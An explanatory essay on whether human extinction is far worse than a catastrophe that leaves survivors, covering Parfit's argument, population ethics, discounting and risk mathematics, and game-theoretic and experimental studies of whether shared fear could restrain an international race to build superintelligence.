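Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is larger or smaller than the gap between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to think the first gap is larger, and measured in deaths, it is. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the first gap is about 8.1 billion deaths and the second is 82 million. But Parfit believed that the second gap was "very much greater".

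His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would be a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99% war could continue this history, but a war that killed everyone would end it. The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If they didn't, the difference between the 99% war and extinction would be much smaller.

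Parfit thought that two groups with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by total happiness, so they would count the lost happiness of everyone who would never be born. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares most about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Someone can therefore accept Parfit's ranking without believing that adding happy people makes the world better.

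Estimates of the loss vary enormously. Rendall cites Richard Posner's "very conservative" estimate from 2004 that extinction would cost $600 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, so it places little value on future people. Rendall also cites an estimate that killing everyone would be roughly a million times worse than killing 99% of people.

### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students to test Parfit's guess about public opinion. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% of people so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the gap between no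 catastrophe and 80% dying or the gap between 80% dying and extinction. The table gives the share of them who chose the second gap, and so judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
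| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors eventually have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

As Parfit guessed, most people in all three samples thought the first gap was greater in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterility versions to test whether sympathy for the victims was drawing attention away from the future. More people judged extinction uniquely bad in those versions, although the effect of sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. Reminding people of the lost future had a larger effect, but still only half of the British participants and a minority of the Americans chose the second gap. Clear majorities did so only when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have a long future without war, crime or depression.

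The researchers attribute this to people neglecting the long term unless something prompts them to think about it. People may instead think about the future but not expect it to be wonderful. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who were more hopeful thought extinction was worse. Either way, the last row of the table suggests that most people don't care only about the death toll, since the catastrophe kills as many people in that version as in the basic one.

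The researchers also put the questions to 71 people who believed that reducing existential risk was the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Specialists who warn the public about extinction may therefore be relying on a judgement that most of their audience does not share.

A newer set of studies suggests that this judgement is hard to shift. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. When Americans ranked eight social goals, preventing extinction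 came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

In one experiment, first considering a risk to a city of a million people roughly halved the likelihood of extinction that participants required, from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and other goals. In another, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply probability by severity. Their priorities again stayed the same, and their estimates of the chance of extinction fell. People may not have applied the lesson to extinction, or they may give special weight to those who are suffering now, which the studies did not measure in detail.

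### Do people who will never exist count?

Parfit's utilitarians assume that adding happy people makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. Jan Narveson summed up their view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If that is right, the billions who might have lived had humanity survived lose nothing that counts, because they never exist.

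Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst outcome that could realistically happen, argues against this with a case from Jonathan Glover. In it, a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile, so theirs is the last generation. Nobody alive is worse off for taking it. McMahan reasons that if the result is still worse, it must be because people who could have had good lives now will not.

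Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts that possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But she argues that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. The avoidable misery of a child who is born therefore counts, while the happiness missed by a child who is never born does not, because that child doesn't exist in the outcome where the loss occurs. This fits the common belief that people have no duty to have children but must do well by any they have.

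But neutrality has an odd consequence, which Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* explains using an argument from John Broome. Suppose one person lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding a second person with a welfare of 1 is neutral, so the result is no worse. Giving both people a welfare of 4 is then an improvement, because it raises total welfare and removes the inequality. The final outcome is therefore no worse than the first, even though the original person has lost a unit of welfare. Adding a life was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled that loss. In a similar case it cancels a gain, so someone who is neutral about new people may struggle to show that humanity's survival is better even when other values favour it.

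Adding up everyone's welfare avoids this problem but leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit could not accept that, and admitted in the same book that he had not found a theory that solved all these problems. He was therefore more confident about the second gap than any theory he had could justify, though he could also point to the value of science, art and justice.

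Even someone who gives no weight to the unborn has reasons to prevent extinction, most obviously the 8.2 billion deaths. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes two philosophers, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who hold that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence but still consider it wrong to cause extinction. Samuel Scheffler, whose view is summarised in New Statesman (2020), adds that most people alive now would despair if they knew humanity was about to end, and that much of what they do assumes others will come after them. This gives the second gap some weight of its own, but probably not enough to make it "very much greater", because only one generation's interests are involved.

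Neutrality can even reverse Parfit's ranking. After a catastrophe with survivors, later generations exist and their suffering counts. If enough of them had lives not worth living, and the happy lives of the others counted for nothing, a quick extinction might be less bad. McMahan (1986) criticised the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red or dead" for ignoring what a nuclear war would do to future generations.

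### Suffering, distance and uncertainty

Some people think a disaster is bad almost entirely because of the pain and early deaths it causes. Negative utilitarians take this view furthest and compare outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, since anyone left alive would suffer at some point. Mogensen notes that few philosophers now take the theory seriously, though many accept that suffering has a special urgency. Greaves notes that some people consider an early extinction good on balance because of the harm humans do to other animals. Even a utilitarian who counts all future happiness therefore has to believe that the future would contain more good than harm before treating its loss as a reason why extinction is worse.

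Another objection is that value in the distant future should count for less. Suppose there are always 10 billion people, each living for 100 years, so that 100 million are born every year. Without discounting, a billion years would contain 100 million billion lives. If each life counts for 1% less with every year of delay, that whole future is worth only about 10 billion lives today.

Whether future lives should be discounted depends on the reason. Counting a life for less only because it comes later is hard to defend. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, saw no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and British guidelines on radioactive waste require at least as much protection for future people as for those alive now. But it is reasonable to discount for the chance that future people will never exist.

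In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who stress the size of the future often forget this. He disputes Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed a billion more years on Earth with a population of 1 billion, which gives 10 million billion lives. One-millionth of one percent of that is 100 million.

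The multiplication is correct, but the risk in it is the total risk over the whole billion years, and humanity would have to survive each of those 10 million centuries. If the chance of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*) to the power of 10 million. For that chance to be even one in 100 million, *r* must be no more than about two in a million. Many of the writers who emphasise existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century. Even a tiny reduction in the total risk would therefore require making every century tens of thousands of times safer than those writers think this one is.

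At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more full centuries, or 40 billion lives if the population stays at 10 billion. At 1%, it can expect 99 centuries and about a trillion lives. In Thorstad's model, a high risk makes preventing any one disaster less valuable, because something else will probably end humanity soon afterwards. He applied the model to a proposed $250 billion programme against biological threats. In the most favourable version of the original estimate, the programme would cost at most $5 for each year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% a century, that rose to between $50 and $200. When Thorstad also assumed that present efforts could not reduce risks in distant centuries, it rose to between $250 and $1,000.

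Those who expect a vast future can reply that the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing once humanity learns to manage its technology. Even a 1% chance of this would make the expected future very large again. Nobody has good evidence for this forecast, but it is also hard to be 99% confident that it is wrong.

Uncertainty about the long run is also less of a problem for extinction than for most other events. Greaves points out that helping someone across a road could change which people are later born and so, by chance, lead to a tyranny a century later. Not helping might do the same, so this possibility is no help in deciding what to do. Extinction would certainly leave no future people, though it is uncertain how many there would otherwise have been and how well they would have lived.

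### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, after which the survivors would fully recover, and that extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. Counting only the living, the expected losses are equal when

P(extinction) × 8.2 billion = P(catastrophe) × 5 billion

Extinction is then as dangerous as the catastrophe if it is about 61% as likely (5 ÷ 8.2). For example, a 6.1% chance of extinction is as dangerous as a 10% chance of the catastrophe. If extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives, and each counts as much as a life today, the loss rises to 108.2 billion lives. Extinction is then equally dangerous if it is 4.6% as likely as the catastrophe. The table repeats the calculation for the other views of the future described above.

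| Future lives counted | Total loss from extinction | How likely extinction must be, relative to the catastrophe, to be equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 billion | 61% |
| All, discounted by 1% a year | 18 billion | 27% |
| Those expected at a 20% risk per century | 48 billion | 10% |
| 100 billion | 108 billion | 4.6% |
| Those expected at a 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 0.5% |
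| Bostrom's 10 million billion | 10 million billion | 0.00005% |

A catastrophe with survivors can therefore be a greater danger than extinction if extinction is sufficiently less likely. How much less likely it must be depends on the value of future lives, which we cannot determine by measuring the risks more accurately.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought extinction from AI about a tenth as likely as a nuclear catastrophe, and the experts thought it a little over a third as likely. If every nuclear catastrophe killed 5 billion people, extinction from AI would be the greater danger if it were more than 61% as likely, counting only the living, or more than 4.6% as likely, counting another 100 billion lives too. Both groups' forecasts fall between these thresholds, so nuclear catastrophe is the greater danger when only the living count, and extinction from AI is the greater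 danger when the additional lives are included.

People who value the future also have more reason to fear the catastrophe, because the survivors might never recover. If there is a one in twenty chance that they never rebuild and the 100 billion future lives are lost, the expected toll of the catastrophe doubles from 5 billion to 10 billion. Extinction would then be equally dangerous if it were about 9% as likely as the catastrophe, which is close to the superforecasters' ratio. Uncertainty about recovery can therefore affect the comparison as much as the forecasts do.

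### How small a risk is small enough?

The same multiplication affects how much risk people should accept. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Before it opened, some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence of safety in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group relied on the fact that the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and the other on the observed rate of exploding stars.

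The second group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The first group had originally described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although by the same calculation it allowed 600,000 expected deaths. The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

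Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. He objected that the limits could not by themselves show that the experiment was safe. The head of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called multiplying the probability by the world's population "absurd" when a journalist asked him about it.

Kent derived a tolerable risk of extinction from the British rules on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents they covered would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five, which allows five millionths of an expected death a year. Dividing that by the world population of 6 billion gives a limit for killing everyone of roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Kent then included future generations, assuming a population of 10 billion for a billion years, with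 each person living for a century. That comes to 10<sup>17</sup> lives, 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year. Kent acknowledged that this step was controversial and that anyone who doesn't think killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone would reject it.

One objection is that such tiny probabilities should not dominate policy. If they did, a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing Bostrom's 10 million billion lives would outweigh the certain deaths of 900,000 people, because the expected loss is a million lives. Almost any new activity might have a tiny chance of ending humanity, and no calculation is reliable enough to exclude a risk of 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The same activity might also have a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves humanity, so the speculative harms and benefits could cancel out.

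Kent agreed that an unforeseen benefit could offset a very small risk, and that a rule nobody could apply consistently would need changing. But he thought it too early to give up, since more theoretical work and a gradual start to the experiments could almost certainly have lowered the collider's limits. He was less impressed by the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. He observed that everyone will die of something, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

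The objection succeeds against the limit of 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, because that limit depends on a guess about the next billion years and nobody could ever show that an experiment met it. The objection is much weaker against the figure of 120 deaths, because that calculation does not count future generations. It assumes only that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people.

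The objection is weaker still for nuclear war and AI, because many published estimates of the chance of extinction are far above one in a million. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can reasonably refuse to let the number of possible future people decide the matter. But a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, the level of risk already used in the British waste rules, would save 8,200 lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today.

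## Why might shared recognition make a danger smaller?

Comparisons of expected loss take the probability of each disaster as given, but people who recognise a danger may reduce it by taking precautions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this idea when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. In its online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they list ten contrasts, which fall into five groups:

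- Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make their own plans.
- Designers of nuclear weapons can estimate the size of the explosion in advance.
- Nuclear weapons are hard to replicate, and no venture-backed companies are expanding the world's stockpile tenfold every year.
- Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild.
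- The world generally agrees that nuclear weapons kill people, and the major powers treat nuclear war as a real possibility and an unacceptable outcome.

Only the last group, which covers two of the ten contrasts, concerns shared recognition. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even the most selfish leader knows a nuclear war could kill their family and ruin the places they love. Written out in steps, the argument from recognition is roughly this:

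1. The leaders of the nuclear powers believe that a nuclear war could kill them and destroy what they care about, and they know that their rivals believe this too.
2. Leaders who share such a belief avoid the outcome themselves and help to stop others from causing it.
3. Their caution has made nuclear war less likely.
4. Leaders do not yet share such a belief about superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence therefore lacks a safeguard that nuclear war has.

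This conclusion is narrower than the claim that AI is the greater danger. A missing safeguard matters little if the risk is already tiny, and a safeguard that usually works can still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares need the other eight contrasts to reach the stronger claim. Premise 3 depends on the historical record and premise 4 on the current state of opinion. Premise 2 is about how people behave once they are afraid, and both game theory and experiments are relevant to it.

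Yudkowsky and Soares apply premise 2 to AI in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that no government that understood the threat would reject a ban on superintelligence, because its leaders would fear for their own lives. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that if leaders thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some country "might be reckless enough to try it". They believe the true odds are far worse. But many people who worry about AI put the chance of extinction closer to 5% than to 100%, so it matters whether believing in a risk of that size would restrain anyone.

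### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 40. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other loses and gets −50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is 25. If either state races, there is also a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both with −1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on how bad and how likely the disaster is.

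Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q* = 100 − 1,100*q*

Holding back is worth 40, so a state does better by racing when 100 − 1,100*q* is more than 40, that is, when *q* is below about 5.5%. If its leaders expect to survive the disaster and rebuild, so that they count it as a loss of only 300, racing is worth 100 − 400*q* and is the better choice for any *q* below 15%. The table gives one state's payoffs when *q* is 10%, between the two limits.

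| | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 |
| It races and its rival holds back | −10 | 60 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −145 | −75 |
| Both race | −77.5 | −7.5 |

When the disaster means a loss of 300, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. When the loss is 1,000, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (40 against −10), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−77.5 against −145). This is an assurance game, in which each state holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

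If two racers are no more dangerous than one, a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too. Joining raises its chance of winning from zero to a half without adding to the risk of disaster. But if one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a risk of 17% or more, a state that rates the harm of a disaster at 1,000 should hold back even while its rival races.

Yudkowsky and Soares' hypothetical 5% chance of disaster is just below the 5.5% limit. At 5%, racing alone is worth 45 to a government and mutual restraint is worth 40. With these payoffs, a government that took the gamble would be following its own interests, though Yudkowsky and Soares call it reckless. At 10%, the departing Anthropic researcher's minimum figure, the same government would hold back if it trusted its rival to do so too.

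Leaders therefore have more reason to hold back from a danger they think is existential than from an equally likely one they think is only catastrophic. But this is only because the expected loss is larger. A 5.5% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 55, and a 15% chance of losing 300 is an expected loss of 45, so leaders would show similar restraint towards a catastrophe they thought nearly three times as likely. Severity here also means how much the people deciding would lose. A leader who cares only about their own life loses as much in a nuclear war that kills them as in the extinction of humanity. Premise 1 can therefore be true of nuclear war even if humanity would survive it.

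The game also shows why the recognition has to be shared. Suppose one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%, and both put the loss at 1,000. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does, so the more worried one should race too. Both should also race if each puts the risk at 10% but thinks the other puts it at 2%. Even when each government knows what the other believes, it still has to judge what the other will do. With a 10% risk, a government should hold back only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will. The required confidence is 27% if the risk is 20%, and 92% if the risk is 6%.

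Learning about superintelligence may make both the danger and the prize look bigger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner making this point against a safety treaty. In his view, governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. In the game, raising the value of winning from 100 to 400 raises the limit from 5.5% to about 26%. A government could then become much more afraid of AI and still have a stronger reason to race. This is less of a problem with *using* nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy, since retaliation can leave the attacker with little to win.

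### Where the boundary lies

Several recent models contain the same division between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, although researchers also call the latter a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, have two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

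(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

A is the value of being first, B is the value of being second, *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and *c* is the shared harm from the risks of acceleration. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 × 80, or 32. Mutual caution is then stable only if *c* is greater than 32.

In a version with many rounds, countries also earn returns from AI along the way. Cooperation is easier if cautious development brings high returns in the meantime and general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival cheats. This threat is weak near the end of the race, because the rival might already have won.

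The same weakness is behind a popular objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which the LessWrong post quotes from the writer Hunter Ash. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. People who fear superintelligence think building it amounts to "firing" it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

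*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when a state gains by racing alone. If doing nothing is worth zero, winning is worth W and doom is worth −D, the state gains only if the chance of doom is below W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The calculation refutes Ash's figure of 50% and shows that a state may have no wish to cheat. It doesn't remove his worry, because a state that wrongly trusts its rival still has no way to hit back.

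The post also describes building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them as an assurance game. In its example, a bomb costs 1 to build and lets a state with a nuclear monopoly take 2 from its rival, so each state is better off building one whether or not the other does. If this is right, leaders could fear nuclear war and still build more weapons. Premise 2 might then hold for using nuclear weapons but not for building them.

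In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety and might still win later. Whether states race or pause depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. It also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

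| | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefits, low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Each figure is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win. In the first row, two states are in an assurance game if they think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be ten times as bad, that belief alone would be enough reason for each to pause even if the other races, because in this model a state that pauses makes a safe outcome more likely.

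In an uneven race, where one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both pause, there is a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Both see the same danger, but the laggard has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners. The two governments therefore need to be more afraid than evenly matched ones before a joint pause is stable, unless the leader can offer the laggard something in return.

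Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' interests than critics assume. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. The model's simplifications are a better reason for caution. It has two players who decide once and agree on how bad a disaster would be, whereas real governments have to win elections and satisfy companies. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

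### What people do when they share a danger

These models assume that players weigh costs and probabilities correctly. In a 2008 experiment on climate change, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how real people behave. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the experiment and partly repeats it. Players in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

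An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player €20 to keep. Players in a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €4 if the chance of loss was 90%, €20 if it was 50% and €36 if it was 10%. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. About half of the groups reached the target at that risk, and groups facing lower risks did worse.

The experiment partly supports premise 2, since people did more to prevent a loss when they thought it more likely. But all the players had read the same rules and knew that the others had too, so recognition was about as complete as it can be, and half of the groups still failed to prevent a loss that was almost certain if they did not pay. The experiment was also an easier test than an arms race, because it had no prize for the player who defected most successfully. However, the players were strangers with a few euros at stake, while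 governments can negotiate for years.

Communication seems to help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When players then made their own choices, the three who had paid nothing, and were therefore richer, still paid much less. But groups avoided disaster far more often when players could make non-binding announcements of what they planned to give. Such announcements should change nothing in a pure prisoner's dilemma, but they can work in an assurance game because a player who expects the others to pay has a reason to pay too.

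Cooperation also depends on knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew its position. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's position turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

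In a later experiment, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, the same researchers measured how much uncertainty it takes. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Ten groups played with each version of the threshold.

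| Threshold | Expected loss to a player who withholds one chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

The middle column explains the collapse. If a group has exactly the 150 chips it needs, anyone who withholds one causes the disaster. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only about 1%, and 1% of €15 is €0.15. Withholding an expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have paid back. So withholding pays in all three versions where every group failed, even though everyone knew that the disaster was real and how much it would cost.

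The two kinds of uncertainty affect nuclear weapons and AI differently. Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, which is uncertainty about the size of the loss, and in the experiments this kind did little harm. Everyone would also know if a country had used a nuclear weapon, so governments have a clear line to defend. But nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so each company or government can tell itself that one more step is probably safe, as a player in the experiments could when withholding one chip. Nuclear crises also have an unknown threshold, because leaders do not know which provocation would start the war.

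Warnings might make a danger smaller by narrowing the uncertainty about where it begins. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions missed a target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the researchers told some of the uncertain groups that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even those groups did not reliably reach the target. This suggests that a vague warning that AI systems are becoming dangerous might change little, while a test that showed fairly precisely where the danger begins could help.

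### Trust, inspection and too much information

If a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, governments that fear it still have to trust one another. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that they could do so with fairly modest safeguards. Their starting point is the case for racing itself, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On the same assumptions, they argue, the race is extremely dangerous for three reasons:

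- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished.
- A system that could defeat any army would be disastrous to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy at home.

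Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will. Inspections could therefore miss a great deal and still provide enough assurance. The threshold in the earlier example is much higher, at 57%, because winning the race is worth far more there relative to mutual restraint.

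Much depends on how badly a state does if it races alone. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They argue that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. A 5% chance of disaster is hardly negligible, but a state in the earlier game would still race at that risk. Their conclusion is most convincing if all three dangers are fairly likely, or if governments value survival far more than victory.

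They also describe a case in which a government recognises the danger and builds superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. More evidence about the danger would change this only if it raised the estimated chance of losing control above 20%. But an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would change the decision without altering anyone's view of the technology.

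*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) appears to point the other way, because in its model more information makes disaster more likely. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

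The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability cannot tell when cutting corners on safety would win them the race. Once they know who is ahead, a close race becomes dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a leader whose advantage is only 0.3 will set its safety at 0.3, and accept a 70% chance of disaster, to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. A leader with a larger advantage can be more cautious. Lower enmity and, in most cases, fewer teams also reduce the danger.

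The information in this model, however, is about capability, not the danger. Every team already knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting safety, so Armstrong and colleagues do not show that recognising a danger makes it worse. Their model also limits how bad a disaster can be, since a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. In Roussel and colleagues' version, a disaster can do a team more harm than winning does it good, and mutual restraint can then be stable even if the winner takes all.

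Their result is still a problem for inspections, which may reveal how close a rival is as well as whether it is keeping its promises. Katzke and Futerman discuss a related trade-off, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its military secrets. This is easiest when inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy.

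Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a project to build superintelligence would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Their argument would be weaker if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that the balance of power can be measured, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and estimates of its capabilities are often wrong.

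Both assessments can be right, because they concern different tasks. Inspectors can check that nobody is running a very large training project without measuring how good each side's AI is. An agreement to continue developing AI carefully would require much more intrusive checks, which could give each side the information that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. A complete halt may therefore be easier to verify than careful development, though governments would have to give up more.

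Some governments might not share the fear at all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of major powers could threaten those governments, and would have to use force if threats failed. In the two-state game, a threat that cut the value of winning from 100 to below 40 would deter even a government that saw no danger. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a conflict might be enough enforcement, but they also count attacks on AI projects among the main dangers of a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to use force in a crisis. Being sure that a rival's project will kill everyone gives a government a strong reason to sign a treaty, but also to bomb the rival's data centre if it does not trust the treaty.

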